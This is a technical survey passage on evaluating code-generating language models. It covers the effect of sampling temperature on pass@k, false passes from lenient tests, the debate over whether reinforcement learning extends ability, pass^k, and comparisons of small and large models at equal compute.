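If a change of temperature lowers a problem's hardness H by a small fraction ε, pass@k rises by about (k/H) × e^(−k/H) × ε, which is largest when H = k. With 100 attempts, a 10% cut in hardness adds about 3.7 points on a problem of hardness 100, but less than 0.01 points on one of hardness 10, which the model already solves almost every time. On a problem of hardness 10,000 it adds 0.1 points, because the model will probably fail at either temperature. As an earlier section showed, the benefit of one extra attempt follows the same pattern, which Orly and colleagues call the Goldilocks effect.

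They are right that the influence of easier problems falls off exponentially, but they say the same of harder problems, whose influence falls only in proportion to their hardness. A problem whose hardness is ten times k still has a quarter of the maximum influence, and many contest problems may be that hard for a small model.

This explains the table fairly well. Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B solve many problems with greedy decoding, and a low temperature helps them solve those problems when they have only one attempt. With 256 attempts, they reliably solve those problems at any moderate temperature, so the score depends on problems that need dozens or hundreds of attempts, for which the best temperature tends to be higher. Qwen3-0.6B has almost no easy problems on LiveCodeBench, so the temperature that suits its hard problems is best even with one attempt. A very small model on very hard problems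 may therefore not need a different temperature for each k.

Choosing a temperature that is too low for the number of attempts costs far more than choosing one that is too high. These are Mistral 7B's scores in percent on the 359 problems that met the 0.1% minimum described earlier:

| Temperature | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.8 | 26.6 | 34.9 |
| 0.3 | 18.6 | 38.0 | 60.8 |
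| 0.5 | 18.1 | 43.8 | 73.3 |
| 0.7 | 17.1 | 47.0 | 79.7 |
| 0.9 | 15.4 | 47.4 | 82.2 |
| 1.2 | 11.2 | 42.0 | 78.1 |

At a temperature of 0.3, which is best for a single attempt, pass@256 is 21 points below its best value. At 0.9, pass@1 is 3 points below its best value. If both scores must come from one set of generated programs, 0.7 is a better choice than 0.3.

### One temperature or several

If different problems prefer different temperatures, it seems natural to spread the attempts over several. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, did this with four Qwen3 models. They drew 1,024 attempts per problem at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy attempt, and counted a problem as solved if anything in the pool passed. These are their results on LiveCodeBench:

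| Model | 1,024 attempts at T = 0.6 | All temperatures pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.7% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.6% | 40.0% |

They concluded that easy problems are solvable at any temperature, while some hard ones are solvable only at particular temperatures. But they acknowledge that the pool contains about twelve times as many attempts as the baseline. The extra attempts would have produced some of the gain without any change of temperature.

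Extra attempts can also make a problem look solvable only at certain temperatures when it isn't. Suppose a problem has p = 0.001 at every temperature. A run of 1,024 attempts then finds no solution 36% of the time, so exactly one of two runs at different temperatures will find a solution 46% of the time. Wu and colleagues cite a mathematics question that Qwen3-4B answered correctly in two of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. If the two temperatures were equally good, two successes would still fall at the same temperature half the time.

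Wu and colleagues ran a single-temperature control with a comparable number of attempts. Qwen3-4B made 13,312 attempts at T = 0.7 on each question of AIME 2025, a 30-question mathematics competition set. It reached some right answers that it had not reached with 1,024 attempts, but they discarded these as lucky guesses after checking the reasoning, and so counted no additional questions as solved. Pooling attempts across temperatures solved two more questions. This is evidence for mixing temperatures on that set, but it comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and 30 questions, none of which involve code.

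For code, the score at a single temperature may not have stopped improving. On the LiveCodeBench problems that Orly and colleagues kept for Qwen3-0.6B, the score at T = 0.6 was still rising, from 75.7% with 256 attempts to 83.6% with 512.

Orly and colleagues compared the strategies at equal numbers of attempts. They also calculated the best possible mix, which means choosing how many of the k attempts to make at each temperature so that the average chance of failure is as small as possible. If fractions of an attempt are allowed, this is a convex problem, so a solver can find the true optimum, and a good whole-number solution lies nearby. The scores in percent are:

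| Model and attempts | Spread evenly | Best single temperature | Best possible mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16 | 23.9 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 256 | 66.5 | 76.3 | 76.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 16 | 41.9 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 256 | 75.9 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

Across all four models and every k up to 512, the best mix of temperatures beat the best single temperature by at most about half a point. The largest gain was for Qwen3-8B with two attempts. Mixing also helps slightly with two attempts in the two-problem example, where one attempt at each temperature scores 50.5%, compared with 49.5% for two low-temperature attempts and 46.9% for two high-temperature ones. By the fourth attempt in that example, using only the high temperature is best.

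Mixing temperatures gains so little because each attempt at one problem's best temperature leaves one fewer for the temperatures that suit other problems. Suppose two equally hard problems peak at different temperatures, each with p = 0.02 at its own peak and almost zero at the other's. With 100 attempts split evenly between the two temperatures, the model has a 64% chance of solving each problem. Using a single temperature in between, where both have p = 0.015, raises that chance to 78%. Splitting is better only if the compromise temperature cuts p to less than about half its peak, for example to 0.008, where the chance falls to 55%. On LiveCodeBench, problems of similar hardness usually share a temperature at which each has a p of at least half its peak.

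Two features of this comparison favour the single temperature. First, the even spread extends to temperatures of 2.0 or higher, where small models write almost no working code, so it is a weaker mix than the one Wu and colleagues used. Second, Orly and colleagues left out problems with a best success probability below 0.1%, which corresponds to a hardness above 1,000. The omitted problems closest to that cutoff are the most influential when k is 1,024. Wu and colleagues base their case on hard problems like the ones omitted.

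The two results are therefore compatible. Up to a few hundred attempts, a single temperature tuned to k does nearly as well as mixing temperatures could. For Qwen3-0.6B, a temperature of 0.6 is within a percentage point of the best result at 256 attempts, so most of the model's rise from 25.7% to 31.4% probably came from the extra attempts. Mixing may still help with many thousands of attempts at problems that a model almost never solves, but nobody has yet shown this for code with equal compute. Mixing is also a reasonable fallback for someone who can't tune the temperature, provided that the range excludes temperatures at which the model breaks down.

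### Changing the temperature within a program

AdapT, a method from 2024, set the temperature token by token, using a high one where the model faced a difficult choice, typically at the start of a block of code, and a low one elsewhere. In the earlier example of a program with 100 routine tokens and one difficult choice, if the right option has a 40% chance at T = 1, the best fixed temperature produces a working program 32% of the time. Sampling only the difficult token at T = 1 and choosing the rest greedily would raise this to 40%.

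*CarBoN* (Tang, Chen and Cavallaro, 2025) adapts the temperature to each problem. It scores a first batch of attempts with a separate reward model, then uses the best ones to learn a temperature and a correction to the token scores for the second batch. On a mathematics benchmark, it reached the same accuracy with as few as a quarter of the attempts. The paper does not evaluate the method on code, where running the tests could replace the reward model.

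### Tuning on the test set

A study that tries several temperatures and reports the best score will tend to report too high a score. Suppose five temperatures are equally good, with a true score of 30%, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest of the five measurements will average 32.3%, which is 2.3 points too high. With ten temperatures, the average error is about 3 points. Even without noise from the attempts, the best-scoring temperature may suit the problems tested better than it suits similar ones.

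Chen and colleagues reported the best of three temperatures for GPT-Neo and the best of two for GPT-J, all measured on HumanEval itself. This slightly favoured those two models in the comparison with Codex. It is more worrying when a study favours its own model by tuning its temperature over a wide range while running the other models at one default setting.

The remedy is to choose the temperature on some problems and report the score on others. When problems are scarce, leave-one-out testing makes better use of them:

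1. Set one problem aside and find the temperature with the best pass@k on all the rest.
2. Record the pass@k of the missing problem at that temperature.
3. Repeat for every problem and average the results.

Orly and colleagues report scores from tuning and scoring on the same problems, and from leave-one-out. For the best single temperature, the largest difference was 1.2 points, for Qwen3-0.6B with 64 attempts (57.6% on the same problems, 56.4% with leave-one-out). For most models and values of k, the two scores were nearly identical. But these scores typically came from at least 1,500 attempts per problem at each temperature. In a study with ten attempts, the scores used to choose a temperature would be much noisier.

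The tuning problems don't need to match the test problems closely in difficulty. Orly and colleagues gave the problems random weights, picked the temperature that looked best under those weights, and scored it with equal weights. For Mistral 7B, even strongly distorted weights usually lowered the score by less than 10%. Qwen3-0.6B was more sensitive to the weights. With four attempts and the most lopsided weights, only 56% of the chosen temperatures kept the loss below 10%. Its tuning set should therefore include plenty of problems with a hardness near the intended k.

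Du and colleagues choose a temperature without using test results. They generate programs at a range of temperatures and measure the average entropy of the token probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens. As temperature increases, entropy rises slowly at first, then sharply as the text starts to become incoherent. They take the temperature at which the logarithm of the entropy begins to curve upwards, and add 0.1 when a single correct attempt is enough. On MBPP with 128 attempts, this method came within 0.6 points of the best tested temperature on average, compared with 0.9 points for a fixed temperature of 0.9.

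## What one success among many attempts shows

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes, but someone still has to find that attempt among the failures. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of a perfect chooser who knows the tests in advance and picks a passing program whenever there is one. On a benchmark, researchers can find the passing program by running the tests. A programmer using an autocomplete tool usually has no tests for code that doesn't exist yet, and wants to read one suggestion instead of a hundred.

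### Choosing without the tests

Chen and colleagues measured the gap on HumanEval with Codex-S, the version of Codex trained further on standalone functions:

| How the program is chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 37.7% |
| Highest mean log-probability among 100 attempts | 44.5% |
| The tests choose among 100 attempts | 77.5% |

The mean log-probability is the logarithm of each token's probability, averaged over the program. It measures how confident the model was at a typical step. Choosing by confidence gained 6.8 points, about a sixth of the possible 39.8 points that choosing by the tests gained.

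Averaging the log-probabilities matters because picking the program with the highest sum can do slightly worse than picking at random, probably because the sum favours short programs. A 20-token program whose tokens each have a probability of 80% has a total probability of 1.2%, while a 60-token program with 90% per token has 0.2%. The short program therefore has the higher sum, even though the long one has the higher mean.

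A model's confidence is a weak guide to which answers are right on the problems where extra attempts matter most. On an easy mathematics question, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's right answers had clearly lower entropy than its wrong ones, a sign of greater confidence. On a hard question, which the model got right twice in 1,024 attempts, the right answers did not reliably stand out. This makes sense because a model most confident in its right answers would tend to give them often, and the question would not be hard for it.

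Majority voting has a similar weakness, because a rare right answer never wins a vote. Brown and colleagues tested voting and reward models (separate models that score answers) on mathematics questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the best selection method improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting on code also takes more work, since two correct programs rarely have the same text. It requires running the programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs.

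A ranker trained on code can do better than confidence alone. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Top Pass*, generated 200 programs per problem, ran the tests, and trained a model to rank right programs above the most convincing wrong ones. On the 165 CodeContests test problems, the ranker's first choice among DeepSeek-Coder's programs solved 9.7%, compared with 5.2% for a random attempt. The ranker had 200 programs to choose from, but a perfect chooser, such as a good set of tests, would have reached 9.8% with only three random attempts.

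### Wrong programs that pass

Tests are a much better way to choose a program than confidence, but they sometimes accept a wrong program, which is called a false pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval. The task is to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which in Python doesn't keep its order. The elements happened to come out sorted on the original tests, but a test with the list 6, 8, 1 exposed the bug.

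More attempts give such programs more chances. Suppose a model can't solve a problem at all, but 0.5% of its wrong programs slip past the tests. The problem then counts as solved with probability 1 − 0.995^k:

| Attempts | Chance that the problem counts as solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The number of problems falsely counted as solved depends on how false passes are spread across the benchmark. If the same 0.5% average comes from a 5% rate on a tenth of the problems and zero on the rest, 100 attempts falsely solve about 10% of the problems, instead of the 39% expected when every problem has the same rate.

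Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on the benchmark's own supposedly correct solutions, and some failed on 35 of 122 problems. Some of those problems allow several right outputs, but the tests accept only one. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same program.

At large k, pass@k is much more sensitive to tests that are too lenient than to tests that are too strict, unless the strict tests reject every correct program. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and the tests reject half of its correct programs, pass@100 falls only from 99% to 92%, because further attempts make up for the rejections. False passes accumulate with more attempts, and nothing offsets them.

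### What stricter tests change

Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+ to catch more of the wrong programs:

1. ChatGPT read each problem's reference solution and wrote about 30 difficult inputs.
2. Software made roughly 1,000 more inputs by small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. The reference solution supplied the expected output for every input.

This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6, by their count, to 764. They also found that 18 of the 164 original reference solutions were defective, and rewrote the whole set. One defective solution, meant to check dates, rejected 31 December because it was missing a pair of brackets.

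They tested 26 models, drawing 200 attempts per problem at each of four temperatures and reporting the best temperature for each k. Almost every score fell, in the worst case by 28.9% of its value at k = 100. Here are five of the small models, with scores in percent:

| Model | pass@1, original tests | pass@1, HumanEval+ | pass@100, original tests | pass@100, HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 39.2 | 34.5 | 89.7 | 82.9 |
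| Mistral-7B | 28.1 | 23.7 | 83.8 | 76.4 |
| CodeGen-6B | 27.7 | 23.6 | 72.7 | 64.6 |
| CodeGen-2B | 18.4 | 15.1 | 66.8 | 55.8 |
| SantaCoder-1.1B | 16.6 | 14.2 | 45.4 | 40.6 |

All five lost more points at 100 attempts than at one. Another way to read the table is to take the problems that a model fails under the strict tests and see how many of them the original tests counted as solved. With one attempt, the share is between 3% and 7% for these models. With 100 attempts it is 8% for SantaCoder, 23% to 31% for the two CodeGen models and Mistral, and 40% for CodeLlama-7B, close to the 39% in the example above. (The 100-attempt scores also come from a higher temperature, which may have contributed.)

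False passes inflate a small model's score over 100 attempts, but they don't explain most of the gain from extra attempts. Under the strict tests, CodeGen-2B still rises from 15.1% with one attempt to 55.8% with 100.

Stricter tests can change rankings too. With greedy decoding, the 34-billion-parameter Phind-CodeLlama solved three fewer problems than ChatGPT on the original tests but six more on HumanEval+. Liu and colleagues also report that SantaCoder-1.1B overtook the much larger InCoder-6.7B. This reversal is weaker evidence because SantaCoder only went from two problems behind to one ahead, and with sampled attempts it already led on the original tests.

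A small set of well-chosen tests can catch most of the wrong programs that hundreds of tests would. Liu and colleagues also selected about 16 tests per problem, mainly by keeping those that had caught wrong programs from other models. ChatGPT's greedy score was 73.2% on the original tests, 65.2% on the small set and 63.4% on the full set.

### Why false passes hurt weaker models more

Suppose the tests let through 2% of all wrong programs, whichever model wrote them. A strong model that is right 90% of the time on a problem produces a false pass in 0.2% of its attempts, so 99.8% of its passing programs are right. A weak model that is right 5% of the time produces a false pass in 1.9% of its attempts, so only 72% of its passing programs are right. Further attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but a passing program from the weak model still has a 72% chance of being right.

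Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*) that imperfect tests limit the accuracy a model can reach through repeated attempts. They imagine a user who generates programs until one passes the tests, then uses that program. With an unlimited budget, the user's accuracy equals the share of passing programs that are correct, averaged over the problems. If a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than this, the weaker model can't match it with any number of attempts.

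The researchers used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to accept programs, and the stricter "plus" versions to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Most models made 200 attempts per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, all at a temperature of 0.8. The models included several that Liu and colleagues had tested and newer ones such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. On both benchmarks, models with lower single-attempt accuracy had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. For several models, the highest accuracy reachable through repeated attempts was below GPT-4o's accuracy with one attempt. A subset of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect.

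The risk also grows with each further attempt, which seems odd when the attempts are independent. The reason is that easy problems drop out early. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama-3.1-8B's results on HumanEval. In it, 58% of problems are easy, with a success probability of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a success probability of 0.13. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those numbers give the following results for a user who stops at the first pass:

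| Attempt | Chance of stopping here with a right program | Chance of stopping here with a wrong one | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

By the third attempt, a newly accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. A user who loses as much from a wrong program as they gain from a right one should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. Unlimited attempts would end with a right program on 72% of problems and a wrong one on the other 28%. Stroebl and colleagues also fitted the simple model to other language models. For almost all of them, making no attempts was best when a wrong program did ten times as much harm as a right one did good.

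In the HumanEval data, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, five attempts or fewer were best for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. The share of false passes rose steeply with k for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The ceiling applies to a user who takes the first passing program and checks nothing else. A user who runs all the passing programs on new inputs and investigates where their outputs differ could beat it, especially if correct programs outnumber false passes. Stroebl and colleagues did not test such remedies, but they found that false passes followed requested conventions for naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did, so code style might also help a user choose among passing programs.

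### Guessing a number and guessing a program

In mathematics, a right answer can come from wrong reasoning. Each answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 tries with probability 64%, and almost certainly in 13,312 tries. Wu and colleagues used these two numbers of tries in the AIME 2025 control described earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the extra right answers invalid after comparing their reasoning with human solutions.

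Lucky guesses matter only when real solutions are about as rare as the guesses. If a model guesses right once in 1,000 attempts and solves a question properly once in 20, then 98% of its right answers come from real solutions. If it solves the question properly once in 10,000 attempts, only 9% do. This probably explains why Brown and colleagues saw so little guessing. They read 105 chains of reasoning behind right answers to school-level word problems, and more than 90% were valid. Even on questions the model got right at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 chains were valid, and three of the other four came from a question whose official answer was wrong.

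A program is harder to guess than a single answer, since it has to give the right output on every test. The difference is smallest for yes-or-no problems with few tests. A program that answered each of seven such tests by coin flip would pass them all once in 128 attempts on average, and 100 attempts would include at least one pass 54% of the time. With hundreds of tests, or with outputs such as lists and long strings, blind guessing almost never succeeds.

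But most false passes are nearly right programs rather than blind guesses, such as the one that lost its sorted order, or one that handles every case except an empty list. They pass because they work on the cases someone thought to test, and the HumanEval+ results show that this is common at k = 100.

### Does a rare success show ability?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check, reliably improves pass@1. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. The answer depends on how they interpret those occasional successes.

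In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics set, an original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at k = 128. They saw the same pattern for code with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They concluded that the training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

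They had three further pieces of evidence:

- The problems that a trained model solved were nearly a subset of those that the original solved.
- On two competition questions, the original model gave the trained model's answers a high probability, so it could plausibly have written them itself.
- Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original's improved its scores slightly, but it still trailed. The gap was therefore not just the result of a temperature that suited one model better.

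Guessing could distort the mathematics results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest questions each model had solved. For the original model, 24 of 25 school-level questions had at least one valid solution, as did five of the six AIME questions they could judge. They did not do this for code because they considered guesses very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k gives the original models too much credit. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which uses the usual estimator but counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a reinforcement-trained version, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge each chain several times. The original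 model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024.

They also offer a theoretical reason. If correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, then rewarding right answers also rewards correct reasoning on average, even though nobody checks the reasoning. The argument assumes that each group of attempts contains both successes and failures. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, and on a problem with p = 0.005, that would happen in 92% of groups of 16 attempts. So the theorem explains why training improves reasoning on problems that a model sometimes solves, but it doesn't show that training helps with the ones it solves most rarely.

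The AIME result also has limits. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and it showed no improvement on a third that contained many physics problems. The judge was a language model, and Wen and colleagues required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so the original model could lose credit for skipping steps even when its solution was valid. Their hand checks support many of the judge's verdicts, but they covered only a sample.

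Wen and colleagues studied only mathematics, and their main objection is weaker for programs that pass strict tests. When an original model overtakes its trained version on HumanEval+, lucky guesses are unlikely to be the reason. But original models don't always overtake their trained versions. The reinforcement training by Le Bronnec and colleagues, described earlier, raised both pass@1 and pass@100 on code. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained on mathematics and code, which kept a lead over its original on LiveCodeBench v6.

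Later training methods try to improve pass@k at large k directly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because the teacher adds outside knowledge, the result is consistent with another finding by Yue and colleagues, that training on a stronger model's solutions does extend what a model can solve.

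The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured therefore seems to come from particular training methods rather than from reinforcement learning in general. For code, a success at large k is good evidence that the model can produce a working program, if the tests are strict. Whether one success in 1,000 attempts should count as an ability is a separate question, and it matters especially for small models.

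### When every attempt has to work

Pass^k (read "pass hat k" or "pass to the k") is the chance that all k attempts pass. For one problem with success probability p,

pass^k = p^k

and the benchmark score is again the average over the problems. At k = 1 it equals pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls:

| Success probability p | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100.00% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 99.97% | 33% |
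| 0.5 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 0.001% |

A model with p = 0.8 looks almost perfect by one measure and unreliable by the other.

The estimator for pass^k is similar to the one for pass@k. With c passes in n attempts, it is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all sets of k attempts that contain only passes. For eight passes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed pass rate of 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%. That shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, whereas the matching shortcut for pass@k underestimates pass@k.

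Each measure suits a different question:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | How often does a single attempt work? |
| pass@k | How often is there a working program among k attempts, for someone who can recognise it? |
| Accuracy after selection | How often does the program that the chooser picks actually work? |
| pass^k | How often does the model succeed k times out of k? |

Jiang and colleagues point out that an engineer who deploys a coding agent runs it once on a task and needs that run to work. Pass@1 describes that case. Pass^k fits a service that gets the same kind of request repeatedly, where one failure in five is too many.

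The best temperature also depends on the measure. In the earlier two-problem example, the high temperature had the better pass@5, 61% against 50%. But the low temperature had the better pass^5, 30% against 4%, because it solved problem A on 90% of attempts instead of 60%.

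## Comparing small and large models at equal cost

Pass@10 gives each model ten attempts, but ten attempts from a large model cost much more than ten from a small one. Suppose that ten attempts by a small model cost as much as one attempt by a large model, and that the large model solves a given problem 50% of the time. If each of the small model's attempts has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 65%, so the small model is the better choice. If each attempt has only a 1% chance, the chance that at least one passes is 10%, and the large model is better. On a benchmark that mixes these two kinds of problem, the small model solves more only if at least 73% of the problems are of the first kind.

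### Computation per attempt

For each token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. An attempt of L tokens by a model with N parameters therefore takes about

2 × N × L

floating-point operations (FLOPs). A 200-token program takes a 7-billion-parameter model about 2.8 trillion operations and a 70-billion-parameter model 28 trillion, so one large attempt costs as much as ten small ones. If the small model writes 400 tokens where the large one writes 200, the ratio falls to five.

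Brown and colleagues use a fuller formula that adds a term for the model referring back to all earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. The formula also counts the prompt only once, regardless of the number of attempts, which can change the comparison a lot. Leaving out the extra term, with a 1,000-token prompt and 200-token programs, one attempt by the 70-billion-parameter model takes as much computation as 55 attempts by the 7-billion-parameter model.

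Let R be the number of small-model attempts that cost as much as one large-model attempt. The small model has the better chance on a problem if

(1 − p_small)^R < 1 − p_large.

The size of the budget doesn't affect this condition, because doubling both models' attempts squares both sides. For R = 10, the break-even points are:

| Large model's p | p that the small model needs |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 |
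| 0.9 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 |

Expected cost is a better comparison for a user who stops at the first passing program. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the expected cost of a correct answer as the cost of one attempt divided by its success probability, p. If a small attempt costs 1 and a large one costs 10, the large model with p = 0.5 costs 20 per solved problem, while the small one costs 10 with p = 0.1 and 100 with p = 0.01. The small model breaks even at p = 0.05 instead of 0.067 because the user makes no further attempts after a success.

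### Code Llama on a fixed budget

Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *The Larger the Better?* using Code Llama, Meta's family of code models. They measured computation and also running time on a machine with eight graphics cards, using the best batch size for each model. The 70B model needed 10.4 times as much computation as the 7B model and took 14.2 times as long.

The table shows their scores, in percent, for numbers of attempts that together cost about as much as one 70B attempt or less. The cost columns show multiples of the cost of one 70B attempt.

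| Model and attempts | Computation | Time | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 4 attempts | 0.38 | 0.28 | 48.9 | 57.3 | 12.1 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 7B, 16 attempts | 1.54 | 1.13 | 68.7 | 71.6 | 23.0 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 13B, 4 attempts | 0.75 | 0.48 | 56.2 | 62.5 | 23.1 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| 34B, 2 attempts | 0.98 | 1.07 | 51.4 | 60.1 | 19.7 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
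| 70B, 1 attempt | 1 | 1 | 46.7 | 57.3 | 22.6 | 5.5 | 1.7 |

On HumanEval and MBPP, four attempts by the 7B model match or beat one by the 70B model with less than half the compute. On APPS, the 7B model needs about 16 attempts to match the 70B model, which takes more compute than one 70B attempt. The 13B model outperforms the 70B model on all five test sets in about half the time. Llama 3 results were similar, with four attempts by the 8B model scoring 54.4% on HumanEval, compared with 47.3% for one attempt by the 70B model.

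These scores depend on unit tests to pick out the passing program. When Hassid and colleagues instead ranked the 7B model's programs by mean log-probability, the top-ranked program was correct less often than a larger model's greedy answer generated in the same amount of time. This was true even when they used the 70B model to rank the programs.

The comparison also favours the small models in two ways. First, all models were sampled at a temperature of 0.8 on HumanEval and MBPP, which suits many attempts better than one. When Hassid and colleagues used greedy answers from the larger models instead, the small models still did at least as well on those two benchmarks. Second, incorrect programs can pass the benchmarks' original tests, which helps a model with 16 attempts more than a model with one. This advantage is harder to rule out.

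### Why harder problems can favour the larger model

Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3-70B-Instruct at equal computation and found that the better model depended on the task. The 8B model always solved more on two sets of mathematics word problems and on MiniF2F, a set of formal proofs, but the 70B model almost always solved more on CodeContests. Lucky guesses may have helped the 8B model on the word problems, but not on MiniF2F, where software checks every step of the proof.

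Brown and colleagues don't explain the difference, but problem difficulty probably accounts for much of it. At equal cost, a small model can do better than a large one despite having a lower p, as long as the ratio between their p values is smaller than the ratio between their costs. In the Code Llama results, the gap in pass@1 widens as problems get harder. The 70B model's pass@1 is 1.7 times the 7B model's on HumanEval, 5 times on introductory APPS problems and roughly 17 times on competition problems, but the 70B model costs only 10.4 times as much. The 13B model falls behind more slowly, with the 70B model's pass@1 rising from 1.4 times its own on HumanEval to 2.8 times on competition problems, well below the 5.3-fold difference in cost.

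A small model's weakness on harder problems can become apparent with larger budgets even when it isn't apparent from pass@1. On introductory APPS problems, the 70B model solves 52.5% with 16 attempts. The 7B model solves only 44.4% with 256 attempts, which take slightly longer than the 70B model's 16, even though its pass@1 is lower by a factor of only 5. With budgets this large, the score depends mostly on the harder problems, on which the 7B model is probably much further behind. The 13B model solves 52.8% with 128 attempts, which take slightly less time than the 70B model's 16.

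The largest model is not always the best choice for contest problems, but a small model needs a reasonable p to benefit from its low cost. Results outside code fit this explanation. *Exstill* (2026) cites a finding by Snell and colleagues that extra computation at answering time lets a small model beat one 14 times its size on problems the small model can partly solve. Erol and colleagues found that cheap models were the most cost-effective on basic arithmetic and school-level problems, while reasoning models were cheapest per correct answer on competition mathematics, despite their higher price per token.

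Training also affects how far a small model falls behind. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling formulas to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. They gave smaller models more attempts so that every model had the same inference budget. For a fixed training budget, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. None of their eight language and reasoning tasks involved code, so the best size for a code model could differ.

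### Time and hardware

The amount of computation often predicts waiting time poorly. To produce one token, a graphics card has to read the model's parameters from memory, and with a single attempt this can take longer than the arithmetic. If the card generates several attempts in a batch, it can use each reading for all of them. Ten parallel attempts by a small model on a private machine may therefore take little longer than one. The advantage is smaller on a busy server, which can also batch different users' requests to a large model. But chat services often keep batches small to reply quickly, as Brown and colleagues point out, while someone drawing many attempts can use the hardware's full capacity.

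A large model may also need several GPUs to fit in memory, and its speed does not rise in proportion to the number of GPUs. In *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) split a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model across four GPUs and made it only 1.7 times faster on average. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ran more slowly on several GPUs than on one. With four GPUs, it would be better to run a separate copy of a small model on each than to split one copy across them.

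Which model uses more resources can depend on how they are measured. In a test from July 2026, described in *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy*, Chiarotto, Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as much time as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B took for one answer. This allowed seven attempts per task in Python and six in C#. The 7B model ran on one graphics card and the 32B model on four, so the small model used at most a quarter of the card time. By the 2 × N × L rule, however, seven attempts by the 7B model take about 1.5 times as much computation as one by the 32B model, if the outputs are equally long.

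The models completed code that depends on other files in the same project, in ten groups of 150 tasks per language. In Python, the 7B model's most confident completion scored higher than the 32B model's answer in all ten groups, by about 0.04 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. In C#, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

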